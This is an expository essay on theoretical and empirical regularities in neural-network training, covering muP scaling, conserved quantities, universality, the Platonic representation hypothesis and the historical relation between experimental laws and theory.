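Theorists instead approached learning rates by studying infinitely wide networks, which nobody could build. Each unit in a network adds up contributions from the layer below. As the layers get wider, sums of many random contributions become predictable, just as a gas has a steady pressure even though its molecules move erratically. An infinitely wide network can therefore be easier to analyse than a finite one. Simon and colleagues compare such limits to the thermodynamic limit in physics.

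The result depends on how the other quantities change with the width *n*. Take a network with one hidden layer,

output = *c* × (*a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *aₙhₙ*),

where *h*₁ to *hₙ* are the features, the values that the hidden units compute from the input using weights of their own. There are two natural choices for *c*.

If *c* is 1/√*n*, random starting values give an output of moderate size. Each parameter has an effect of about 1/√*n* on the output, so a step of gradient descent moves each parameter by about 1/√*n*. All *n* movements push the output in the same direction, so the output changes by about *n* × 1/√*n* × 1/√*n* = 1. The network learns, but the movement of each hidden unit's weights shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the features barely change from their random starting values. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that training such a network amounts to fitting a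 model that is linear in its parameters, a problem mathematicians already understood well.

If *c* is 1/*n* and the learning rate is *n* times larger, each parameter moves by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. The output changes by about *n* × 1/*n* × 1 = 1, as before, but the features now change too, however wide the network is. Theorists call this the rich regime and call the one with frozen features the lazy regime.

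Meterez and colleagues note that features change quickly in real networks, which makes the lazy, or frozen, approximation inaccurate at ordinary widths and learning rates. The edge of stability is further evidence of this. In the lazy limit the curvature doesn't change during training, so the sharpness cannot rise to 2/*η*, and Cohen's group found in 2021 that it did rise less in wider networks.

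The frozen approximation is still useful over short stretches. Meterez's group froze the features of its language model at various points in training and continued training from there. When the group froze them 10% of the way through, the frozen model's progress matched the real model's to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the run, but when it froze them at 90%, the match lasted until the end.

### A learning rate that transfers

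Greg Yang and Edward Hu (2021) looked for the scaling that lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging as the width grows, and called it the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. Its learning-rate rule for hidden layers can be derived in a few lines. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the size of the gradient. A unit with *n* inputs of moderate size then changes its output by about *n* times the learning rate, because the movements push the output in the same direction. To keep that change the same at every width, the learning rate must be proportional to 1/*n*.

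With 1,000 inputs per unit, for example, a learning rate of 0.001 changes the output by about 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same rate changes it by about 10, and lowering the rate to 0.0001 brings the change back to about 1. The first layer's learning rate stays fixed because widening the network doesn't give that layer more inputs. μP also specifies how the starting values and the scale of the final output should depend on width.

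Finding a good learning rate by trial takes a lot of compute on a large model. Under μP, networks of different widths should behave alike once they are wide enough, so the best learning rate for a narrow network should also suit a wide one. How wide they must be can't be derived from the mathematics, so researchers had to test it by experiment.

Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI did so in 2022, in *Tensor Programs V*. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192, but under μP it barely moved. They then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for a version with 6.7 billion, which had the same depth but a width of 4,096 instead of 256. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation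 as the final training run. In another test, they used settings tuned on a model with 13 million parameters to outperform BERT-large, which has 350 million.

A sceptic can object that none of this needed infinite networks. Developers already knew from experience that larger models need smaller learning rates. Across OpenAI's GPT-3 models, trained in 2020, width rose from 768 to 12,288 and the learning rate fell from 0.0006 to 0.00006. A tenfold drop over a 16-fold increase in width corresponds to a power of −0.83, not far from the −1 that μP gives for hidden layers, though the comparison is rough because the batch size changed too. The toy calculation about Adam above also uses no limit theorem. In 2023 Yang, James Simon and Jeremy Bernstein published a derivation of μP from an elementary condition on the size of each layer's updates.

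I think the objection is right that the theory wasn't strictly necessary, but the theory was more useful than the objection implies. A search over a single learning rate would miss that different layers need different rules, and a search over a separate exponent for every kind of layer would be large. The theory narrowed the search to a few options.

Earlier theory may also have narrowed the search for scaling rules too much. Katie Everett and colleagues (2024) trained tens of thousands of models, with up to 26.8 billion parameters, using several scalings and optimisers. Every scaling allowed the learning rate to transfer between model sizes if each layer's learning rate was scaled by the right power of width, and a new version of the standard scaling did better than μP. The assumptions in earlier theory would often have ruled out the best way to scale the learning rate. μP also covers only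 width. Depth, batch size and length of training need their own rules, and CompleteP, a later scheme that Meterez's group used, extends the approach to depth.

### Quantities that training conserves

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, in a broad class of physical systems, every continuous symmetry comes with a conserved quantity. For example, energy is conserved if the laws of motion do not change over time. Neural networks also have symmetries, some of which lead to conserved quantities in a similar way.

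The smallest example has two parameters:

output = *a* × *b* × input.

Doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves the output unchanged, and so does any other factor in place of 2. Now suppose training follows gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let *L*′ be the slope of the loss with respect to the product *ab*. By the chain rule, and leaving out the learning rate, which only sets the speed,

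rate of change of *a* = −*bL*′

rate of change of *b* = −*aL*′.

The rate of change of *a*² − *b*² is therefore 2*a*(−*bL*′) − 2*b*(−*aL*′) = 0. However the loss behaves, *a*² − *b*² keeps its starting value. (Noether's theorem itself doesn't apply here, because gradient flow runs downhill and stops, unlike a frictionless physical system. The reason is more direct: the loss has no slope along the symmetry, so training never moves in that direction.)

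The conserved quantity predicts where training will end. In the earlier example, the input is 2 and the correct output is 6, so any *a* and *b* with *ab* = 3 fit perfectly. If training starts from *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the conserved value is 4, and the only positive solution with *ab* = 3 and *a*² − *b*² = 4 is *a* = 2.37, *b* = 1.27. If it starts from *a* = *b* = 1, it must end at *a* = *b* = 1.73.

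Real gradient descent takes finite steps, and the conservation is then only approximate. Working out one step gives

new (*a*² − *b*²) = (1 − *η*²*L*′²) × old (*a*² − *b*²).

When training starts from *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the value from 4 to about 3.61 by the end, and a learning rate of 0.001 reduces it only to about 3.97.

This small leak also produces self-stabilisation. At a perfect fit, the sharpness of this model is 8(*a*² + *b*²), which is 57.7 for the solution where the conserved value *a*² − *b*² is 4. At a learning rate of 0.038 the threshold is 52.6, so gradient descent cannot settle at this solution. If it starts close by, it oscillates, and each oscillation reduces *a*² − *b*² and with it the sharpness. The oscillations can die out only after *a*² − *b*² has dropped below about 2.7.

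The same symmetry exists in large networks whose units replace negative values with zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and any bias by a positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, doesn't change the network's output. Gradient flow therefore conserves, for each unit, the sum of the squares of the incoming weights and any bias minus the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights. In *Neural Mechanics*, Daniel Kunin and colleagues (2021) derived a family of such laws, with corrections for finite steps and other features of real training, and confirmed them on a standard image network.

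These laws don't hold for most language models. Developers usually add weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the parameters and makes the conserved quantity decay exponentially. Adam also breaks them because it rescales each parameter's slope separately.

### The five questions again

| | Edge of stability | 2 bits per parameter | μP | Conserved quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Many designs with full batches; a noisier form in language models | Transformers with up to 0.5 billion parameters, on artificial facts | Networks that differ in width | Networks with the symmetry, in the limit of small steps |
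| Interventions | Sharpness follows changes in learning rate and momentum | Survives changes of design, but not rare facts or junk | Survives changes of width | Survive changes of data and loss, but not of optimiser |
| What is general | The form and the constant 2 | The proportionality, but not the constant | The powers of width, but not the best learning rate | The form; starting values set the amount |
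| New cases | Momentum thresholds | A related formula worked at 1.5 billion parameters | Settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter model | Where training ends |
| Derivation | For the plateau, but not the rise | None | Yes | Yes |

The constants that hold across many networks, such as the 2 in 2/*η* and the power of −1 in μP, come from the update rule and the arithmetic of layers, which people wrote down and can analyse. The storage figure also depends on the data and on how often the network sees it. So do the scaling exponents, at least according to Cagnetta. If this pattern is general, laws with fixed constants will be easier to find for the training process than for what a network has learned from a particular body of text.

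## Two meanings of universality

Researchers call many regularities in networks "universal", but they use the word in two senses. In the first, a law is universal if it applies to every system, as gravity acts on every mass. Allen-Zhu's "universal laws of all LLMs" would be universal in this sense. In the second, a behaviour is universal if it doesn't depend on the details of the systems that show it. For example, Qiu's group collapsed loss curves from networks of different sizes onto a single curve that doesn't depend on size. A regularity can be universal in one sense but not the other. Every pure substance has a freezing point, but the temperature depends on the details of its molecules. Other behaviours depend on almost none of a system's details but occur only in a limited family of systems.

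### Fluids, magnets and renormalisation

The second sense comes from physics. In a suitably filled flask of liquid carbon dioxide and its vapour, heating makes the liquid less dense and the vapour denser. At about 31°C, the critical temperature, the two become identical. Just below this temperature, *T*c, the difference between their densities is proportional to (*T*c − *T*)^0.326. Magnets also have a critical temperature, at which they lose their magnetisation. In magnets whose atoms can point only up or down, the magnetisation falls to zero with the same exponent. Going from 1% below the critical temperature to 0.1% below it divides both the density difference and the magnetisation by 10^0.326, or about 2.1.

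The forces between carbon dioxide molecules have little in common with those between magnetic atoms. Renormalisation, which Kenneth Wilson applied to critical points in 1971, explains why the exponents still agree. It tracks how the description of a system changes at larger and larger scales.

A simpler system shows how it works. Take a sheet of cells on a triangular grid, each of which conducts electricity with probability *p*. To zoom out, group the cells in threes, and count a group as conducting if at least two of its cells conduct. The probability of that is

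*p*′ = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.5, *p*′ is also 0.5, so the sheet looks the same at every scale. This value of *p* is the critical point. If *p* is 0.51, zooming out gives 0.515, then 0.5225, so the distance from the critical point grows by a factor of about 1.5 each time. Each step also shrinks every length by √3, because three cells become one. Near the critical point, the typical patch size therefore varies as |*p* − 0.5|^(−*ν*), where 1.5^*ν* = √3. That gives *ν* ≈ 1.35, and the exact value is 4/3. On a square grid the critical value of *p* is 0.593 instead of 0.5, but the exponent is still 4/3.

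Real materials have many more properties than *p*, such as the forces between atoms that are not immediate neighbours. Near a critical point, zooming out weakens the effect of nearly all of them. An effect that halves at each step falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. The few properties whose effects grow, such as the distance from the critical temperature, determine the exponents.

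Physicists call a set of systems that share exponents a universality class. A system's class depends mainly on its number of dimensions and the directions in which its atoms can point. Magnets whose atoms can point in any direction have an exponent of about 0.37, while a magnet one atom thick whose atoms point only up or down has one of 1/8.

A universality class would be a set of differently built networks that share an exponent or some other measurable behaviour because their differences matter less as the networks grow. A full account would also name the few features that decide which class a network belongs to. In one example from theory, Simon and colleagues note that, as width goes to infinity, every way of scaling the hyperparameters that neither stalls learning nor makes it blow up leads to either the lazy regime or the rich one. Scaling exponents might also define classes, and if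 Cagnetta's group is right, the kind of text is one of the features that decide a network's class.

### The same noise, nearly the same image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. If the steps add no randomness, each noise pattern leads to exactly one image. There is no obvious reason for two separately trained models to turn the same noise into the same image.

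Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The models differed in training method and in how they removed noise. Most were convolutional networks called U-Nets, but one was a Transformer. The researchers started every model from the same 10,000 noise patterns and used a network built to detect copied images to judge whether two outputs matched. Even the two least similar models produced matching images for 70% of the patterns.

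The agreement has two causes, depending on the amount of training data. For a finite set of images, the function with the lowest possible training loss has an exact formula and can only reproduce those images. Large networks trained on few images agreed because they came close to this function and had all memorised the same images. With more training data, the agreement weakened, then returned once the models were producing new images.

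Zhang's group found little such agreement in GANs and VAEs, two older kinds of image generator. The training objective is probably part of the reason. Diffusion models usually learn to remove noise with a squared-error loss, which has only one best output for each noisy image, the average of all the clean images that could lie behind it. A GAN can match noise patterns to images in any way, as long as its images look right as a collection. The agreement between diffusion models also weakened when the researchers used them to fill in missing parts of images. U-Nets still agreed with U-Nets and Transformers with Transformers, but the two designs agreed notably less with each other.

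### Measuring whether two representations are alike

Networks' outputs are easier to compare than their representations. One network may represent an image with 768 numbers and another may represent its caption with 4,096, and the numbers are unlabeled. Researchers therefore compare how each network arranges a set of items. In this invented example, each network uses a single number per item.

| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Car | Van |
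|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Language model | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 21 |

One measure is how often an item has the same nearest neighbour in both models. Here only the dog's nearest neighbour differs, being the cat in the vision model and the wolf in the language model, so the overlap is 4 out of 5, or 0.8. Unrelated models would score 0.25 on average, because each item has four possible neighbours. Real studies usually take the 10 nearest neighbours of each item and average the fraction that the two models share.

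Global measures use all the distances at once. The ten distances in one model correlate at 0.94 with those in the other, largely because both models put the animals far from the vehicles. Despite this high correlation, the proportions differ. The distance between wolf and car is 2.5 times the distance between dog and wolf in the vision model, but 17 times in the language model.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

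Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

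Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours its captions shared with the images in the vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same, though chance would give 0.01. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

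They also argued mathematically for what the endpoint could be. Some networks learn by telling things that occur together from things paired at random. For them, the ideal similarity between *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur together. If bread and butter each appear in 1% of scenes, and appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. Now suppose that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and one caption. The probabilities are then the same for images as for captions, so the ideal similarities are the same too.

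Real images and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. They suggest that models can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

### How much depends on the measure

Larger models can look more alike by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. Many global measures of similarity give higher scores to wider representations, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and a pair of 30-layer models has 900 layer pairs that could produce a high score.

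To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the best score each time. They took as a threshold the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded, then rescaled:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score was below the threshold. An observed score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14.

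Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a global measure called linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

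Later papers disagree about whether convergence extends beyond local structure. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of connections, which spans the whole collection. The number of connections that two models shared also tended to rise with model size, but the rise flattened when the lengths of the connections had to agree closely too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared connections joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so counting them mostly repeats the earlier nearest-neighbour measure. They also found that calibrated CKA still rises with language-model size if researchers compare middle layers or last layers instead of searching for the best match. On this evidence, nobody has ruled out global convergence.

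A more serious problem for the Platonic hypothesis is that the measured agreement between models falls as the comparison set grows. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models match it. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make of car. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the set from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's and a language model's 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

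Part of this fall is unavoidable. Shi and colleagues point out that an item's 10 nearest neighbours among 15 million are much closer to it than its 10 nearest among 1,024, so the test requires finer agreement. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the same test. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the set, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. So the two kinds of model seem to group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words.

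Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models do not continue the upward trend. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to older models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than a simple average would. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced at least some of this to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, the overlap of 21 language models with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with their scores on a general-knowledge test. Cutting the captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. The overlap did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability.

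The best overlaps between vision and language models in Herbst's study were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. An overlap of 0.3 is much better than 0.16, but Herbst and colleagues also used sets of 1,024 items, so the objection about fine detail still applies.

### Moving representations between networks

Another kind of test uses something from one network in another. Huh and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another through a simple trained connection. The combination worked well even when the two networks had been trained on different collections of images.

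*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends this to language and vision. Each word has a direction in a model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately aligns one model's directions with another's. The researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the internal state of a model that handles both images and text, at one region of an image. The second model then named a different object in that region and nowhere else. This intervention is stronger evidence than a similarity score, but the second model had also learned from text, so the test doesn't isolate what a network can learn from images alone.

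In 2025, Jha and colleagues also translated embeddings, the lists of numbers that models produce to summarise their inputs, from one model to another without matched examples to learn from. They required that translating an embedding into the other model's form and back should return the original. Koepke and colleagues object that successes in matching images with text come from restricted collections and do not scale to realistic data.

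The weights themselves are harder to compare, because swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the order of a network's weights but not its output. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that, once researchers correct for this reordering, networks of the same design often end training in the same low-loss region, even from different random starts. Researchers can then merge separately trained networks and keep some of the abilities of each. Networks of different designs don't have corresponding weights to compare, so this evidence can't show that design is irrelevant.

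### Data, methods or the world

Networks could be alike because they learn from the same data, because people train them in similar ways, or because the world has a structure that any good learner will find. The experiments only partly separate these explanations.

Networks can learn similar functions without seeing the same examples. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) trained two noise-removing networks on non-overlapping parts of a dataset. Given enough images, the two learned nearly the same function and generated images that were in neither training set. But both parts came from the same dataset, so their images had the same statistics.

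The same experiments show that training methods and design matter. The networks broke images down into oscillating patterns that follow contours, which suits photographs. They did the same with artificial images for which this was not the best approach, so the images can't have been the reason. Design may also explain why U-Nets and Transformers agree less when filling in images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this task gives the networks inputs unlike their training data, which would let differences in design affect the results more. Few studies have isolated the effect of design. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), for instance, uses only U-Nets because controlled comparisons between designs are delicate.

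The best evidence that the structure of the world makes models alike is the agreement between vision and language models, since they receive different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues think that fewer representations are suitable when a network has many tasks to do, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. They also found that a map of colours based on which ones occur together in photographs roughly matched a map from language models, and that both resembled the way people perceive colours.

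But people chose what to photograph and what to write about, and Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough to explain agreement on broad categories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may also introduce bias, because they often want AI systems to resemble people and build them accordingly. An artificial world would allow a cleaner test. Experimenters could generate images and descriptions of it separately, then change which objects occur together only in the images. If representations follow the statistics of a model's training data, only the vision model's representations should change, whatever the two models' designs.

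Different aspects of a representation may also have different causes. Shi and colleagues proved that, in one simple model, two learners with different objectives put the distances between items in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. Real models are likewise more similar in which items are neighbours than in how far apart items are. This suggests that the data determine which things are related, while the training objective affects how far apart the network puts them. However, trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions contradicted several of their predictions.

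### Whether shared behaviour implies a simple theory

Simon and colleagues take universal behaviour as a sign that a simple explanation may exist. If many networks behave alike despite their differences, their behaviour should depend mainly on what they have in common, and describing what they share should be simpler than describing any one network.

The first step is sound if the networks really do differ in the relevant ways, which is doubtful when most of them are Transformers trained on similar text. The second step is weaker, because what the networks have in common may be complicated. Two accurate maps of London agree on thousands of streets. We can study that agreement without knowing how the mapmakers worked, but no short formula gives the layout of London. If networks converge because they all learn the structure of language, a theory could leave out most details of the networks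 but would still have to describe language.

In physics, systems need to share only a few facts about their dimensions and directions to have the same exponents. Those exponents are also only a few numbers, whereas two representations can agree or disagree about the position of every item. The closest parallel in networks would therefore be a shared exponent rather than a shared representation.

Simon and colleagues also compare universality to convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems evolve similar solutions. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both swim fast, and the physics of drag explains the shape without explaining the rest of the animal. Work they cite on diffusion models similarly predicts several features of the models' behaviour accurately, assuming only that the networks favour local patterns and adapt to the geometry of images.

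## Whether laws can be found without a higher-level theory

In 1945, 26 years before Wilson's work on critical points, the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids, including neon, oxygen and methane, against temperature. He divided each fluid's densities and temperatures by their values at its critical point, and the measurements fell onto one curve with an exponent of about one third, which nobody could yet explain. But his choice of axes had a basis in earlier theory. Van der Waals had given reasons in 1880 for dividing by the critical values, using a theory that wrongly predicted an exponent of one half.

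Many researchers expect to find laws of neural networks in a similar way, by experiment and ahead of any explanation. Their argument has four premises:

1. Other sciences found laws before they could explain them.
2. Networks are unusually easy to study, because researchers can record every quantity and repeat every experiment.
3. Researchers have already found useful laws of networks this way.
4. People can use a law before anyone explains it.

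They conclude that research can keep finding laws of networks without first having a higher-level theory.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if every premise is true. The history in the argument is about finding laws without an explanation for them, as Guggenheim did. But he did have part of a higher-level theory, from which he knew what to plot.

### What Kepler, Boyle and Ohm already knew

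Kepler's first two laws, from 1609, describe how a single planet moves. Its orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and it speeds up as it gets closer to the Sun. To find them, Kepler measured distances from the Sun, whereas Copernicus had used the centre of the Earth's orbit. Kepler did this because of his theory that a force from the Sun pushes the planets along. The theory was wrong, but it led him to the right starting point. He also relied heavily on Tycho's observations. The best circular orbit for Mars missed some of them by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon, and Kepler gave up circles rather than ignore the gap.

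Robert Boyle had even more help. In experiments published in 1662, Boyle trapped air in the short, sealed arm of a J-shaped tube and squeezed it by pouring mercury into the long arm. Three of the measurements were:

| Volume of air | Extra mercury (inches) | Extra mercury plus 29.1 | Volume × total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 29.1 | 1,398 |
| 24 | 29.7 | 58.8 | 1,412 |
| 12 | 88.4 | 117.6 | 1,411 |

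The last column is constant to within about 1%, which is Boyle's law. It is constant only because the pressures include an added 29.1 inches for the weight of the atmosphere. Evangelista Torricelli had worked out in the 1640s that air presses on everything beneath it. An experimenter who didn't know this would have seen the pressure triple when the volume halved from 24 to 12, and would have recorded zero pressure in the first row. Boyle also knew what form of law to look for, because Richard Towneley had suggested that pressure and volume are inversely proportional. Boyle's table included a column of the pressures this hypothesis implied. Daniel Bernoulli explained the law in 1738 by deriving it from the motion of particles.

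Georg Ohm published a logarithmic formula for electric currents in 1825, but it was wrong, partly because his batteries weakened during use. He found the right relation in 1826 with a steadier source, and in 1827 presented it in a theory modelled on Joseph Fourier's account of heat flow.

Steam engines are the other standard example, but they are a technology rather than a law. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of engine efficiency in 1824, so people can build and improve a technology without a theory. Simon and colleagues point out that a technology can also prompt a theory that explains far more than the machine, and they think aeroplanes did the same for aerodynamics. But Carnot reasoned about an idealised engine to find that the temperatures of the boiler and the condenser limit the efficiency of any heat engine, so the example doesn't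 show that a century of tinkering produced the laws.

Some philosophers of science hold that theory comes first in most of science, and that work without it is engineering. Karl Popper once began a lecture by telling physics students in Vienna to observe carefully and write down what they saw, and they asked what they were supposed to observe.

Still, the amount of theory needed can be very small. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, noticed that the wavelengths of the four known visible lines of hydrogen, in nanometres, fit

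364.56 × *n*²/(*n*² − 4)

for *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Balmer knew of no mechanism and had little to go on except a liking for simple ratios. For *n* = 7 the formula gives 397.0, a line that astronomers had already measured without Balmer's knowledge. Niels Bohr explained the formula in 1913.

But lists of such cases leave out the failures. In 1766 Johann Titius noticed that most of the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, are close to 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^*m* for whole numbers *m*. Uranus, discovered in 1781, is at 19.2, and the formula gives 19.6. Ceres, discovered in 1801, is at 2.8, which matches the formula. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.1, and the formula gives 38.8. Before Neptune's discovery, the formula had predicted at least as well as Balmer's had by 1885, and nobody had a theory they could have used to work out which of the two would last.

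So the first premise is true of explanations. Kepler, Boyle and Guggenheim all had some higher-level theory, though it was incomplete and sometimes partly false. They mostly needed it to identify the right quantity to measure.

### Recording everything and knowing what to plot

The second premise is mostly right. Gal (2015), in *The Science of Deep Learning*, pointed out that in a single day one person can think of a hypothesis, derive a prediction and program the experiment that tests it. Physicists usually need separate specialists for theory and experiment, and expensive apparatus.

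That remains true of small networks, but few people can repeat a training run that costs $100,000 even once. Software experiments are also harder to repeat than they may seem. Nguyen distinguishes between getting similar numbers with a fresh implementation of a method and reaching the same conclusion when the set-up changes. Researchers often fail at both. Two implementations of the same learning algorithm can perform very differently, and rankings of algorithms often change when someone tries a wider range of settings.

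The bigger difficulty is knowing what to look at, which was also the problem Popper's students had. If a training run records 100 bulk quantities, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three to plot, even before anyone tries ratios or logarithms. As Simon and colleagues concede, most of these plots would show no simple law unless someone happened on the right quantity.

Water in a pipe, an example they use for a related point, shows what the right quantity can look like. Slow water flows smoothly and fast water becomes turbulent, but the speed at which this happens depends on the pipe and the liquid. The regularity appears when someone plots the Reynolds number instead:

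density × speed × diameter / viscosity.

Flow in a pipe is usually smooth when its Reynolds number is below about 2,000, whatever the liquid. Water therefore usually flows smoothly at up to about 20 centimetres per second in a pipe 1 centimetre wide, but only up to about 2 centimetres per second in a pipe 10 centimetres wide. An experimenter who recorded only speeds could work for years without finding a general threshold.

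Training has similar combinations. If a network takes two steps with learning rate *η* on two batches of examples, whose average slopes are *g*₁ and *g*₂, its parameters move by −*η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂). If it instead takes one step on the merged batches with twice the learning rate, the average slope is (*g*₁ + *g*₂)/2, so the parameters move by −2*η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂)/2, the same amount. The match is only approximate because the first step slightly changes *g*₂. Two training runs should therefore behave alike if they have the same ratio of learning rate to batch size and process the same number of examples. Practitioners used this as a rule of thumb, and theorists later derived it by treating training as a random process in continuous time. For Adam and similar optimisers, theorists argue that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

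Working out what to plot here takes three lines of algebra, not a general theory of networks. Physicists get a lot of this guidance from units alone. The Reynolds number, for example, is a pure number because its metres, kilograms and seconds cancel. The learning rate multiplied by the sharpness is also a pure number. Multiplying the loss by ten makes the sharpness ten times as large, and the learning rate must then be ten times smaller to produce the same training run, so their product stays the same. That was a reason to try the product first when looking for a law about sharpness, and at the edge of stability it settles near 2.

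When everything can be measured, a wrong guess does little harm. Researchers still have to come up with the right guesses, but experiments take so little effort that researchers can start from very weak theories.

### Useful laws and isolated puzzles

Scaling laws are the obvious support for the third premise. Simon and colleagues also list regularities that researchers found by looking inside trained networks. One is neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues reported and named in 2020. Late in the training of an image classifier, the last hidden layer's representations of images in the same class gather around a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart, so that three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. Theorists showed a year later that this arrangement minimises the usual loss with a little weight decay.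 Another regularity is that each layer of a language model reduces a measure of next-token prediction error by about the same factor.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that research of this kind is always worth the effort. They look at three famous findings:

- Double descent: as a network gets more parameters, its loss on new examples falls, rises and then falls again.
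- Grokking: a network fits its training data perfectly early on but does well on new examples only much later.
- The lottery ticket hypothesis: a large untrained network contains a small one that would do just as well if trained alone.

Practitioners seldom encounter double descent, grokking or the small networks of the lottery ticket hypothesis, although the papers that introduced these findings had 7,272 citations between them by June 2025. Ordinary precautions against overfitting remove double descent, and it generally doesn't appear in the scaling studies by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups. Grokking mostly occurs on small artificial datasets, unless researchers start the network with parameter values much larger than usual. The small networks of the lottery ticket hypothesis exist, but the original way to find one requires training the large network first, so it doesn't reduce the training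 needed.

Jeffares and van der Schaar mainly object to how people explain puzzles such as double descent and grokking. They illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd theory. They rounded the parameters of some networks and counted how many were prime numbers. In both cases, the count tracked performance on new examples, even though it was computed without the correct answers. One could invent a story about hidden arithmetic in the data to explain this, but nobody would build better networks by making more of their parameters prime.

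They call this a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, which fits the finding it was made for and implies nothing elsewhere. A broad explanatory theory covers many cases and can fail in any of them. Statisticians used to expect that once a model is complex enough to start getting worse on new examples, making it more complex will only do further harm. Double descent is useful because it made them revise this expectation, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a bigger model. A complete record of a network's arithmetic has the opposite problem to the prime numbers, because it accounts for everything the network does but we learn almost nothing general from it.

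One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which puzzles will matter. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer that funders and researchers make such estimates all the time, and that an estimate can be noisy without being random. But their own examples show how noisy the estimates are. Probably nobody would have predicted that work on grokking would lead to a more numerically stable version of the softmax, or that ideas from the lottery ticket work would contribute to more efficient ways to adapt large models.

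Ziming Liu gives nearly the opposite advice in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, asking researchers to study phenomena without aiming for immediate usefulness. But Liu agrees with Jeffares and van der Schaar that the next practical step is to publish careful descriptions of phenomena that others can easily reproduce.

None of this applies to scaling laws, which developers use to plan large training runs. Hestness's group found these laws even though earlier theory had mostly predicted the wrong exponents. But few useful laws have been found with so little help from theory. The threshold at the edge of stability came from a textbook calculation, and theorists derived μP before anyone tested it on large models.

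### Using a law without understanding it

Telegraph engineers used Ohm's law for decades before anyone knew about electrons. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. So the fourth premise is true, and the dispute is about what people lose if they don't go on to look for an explanation.

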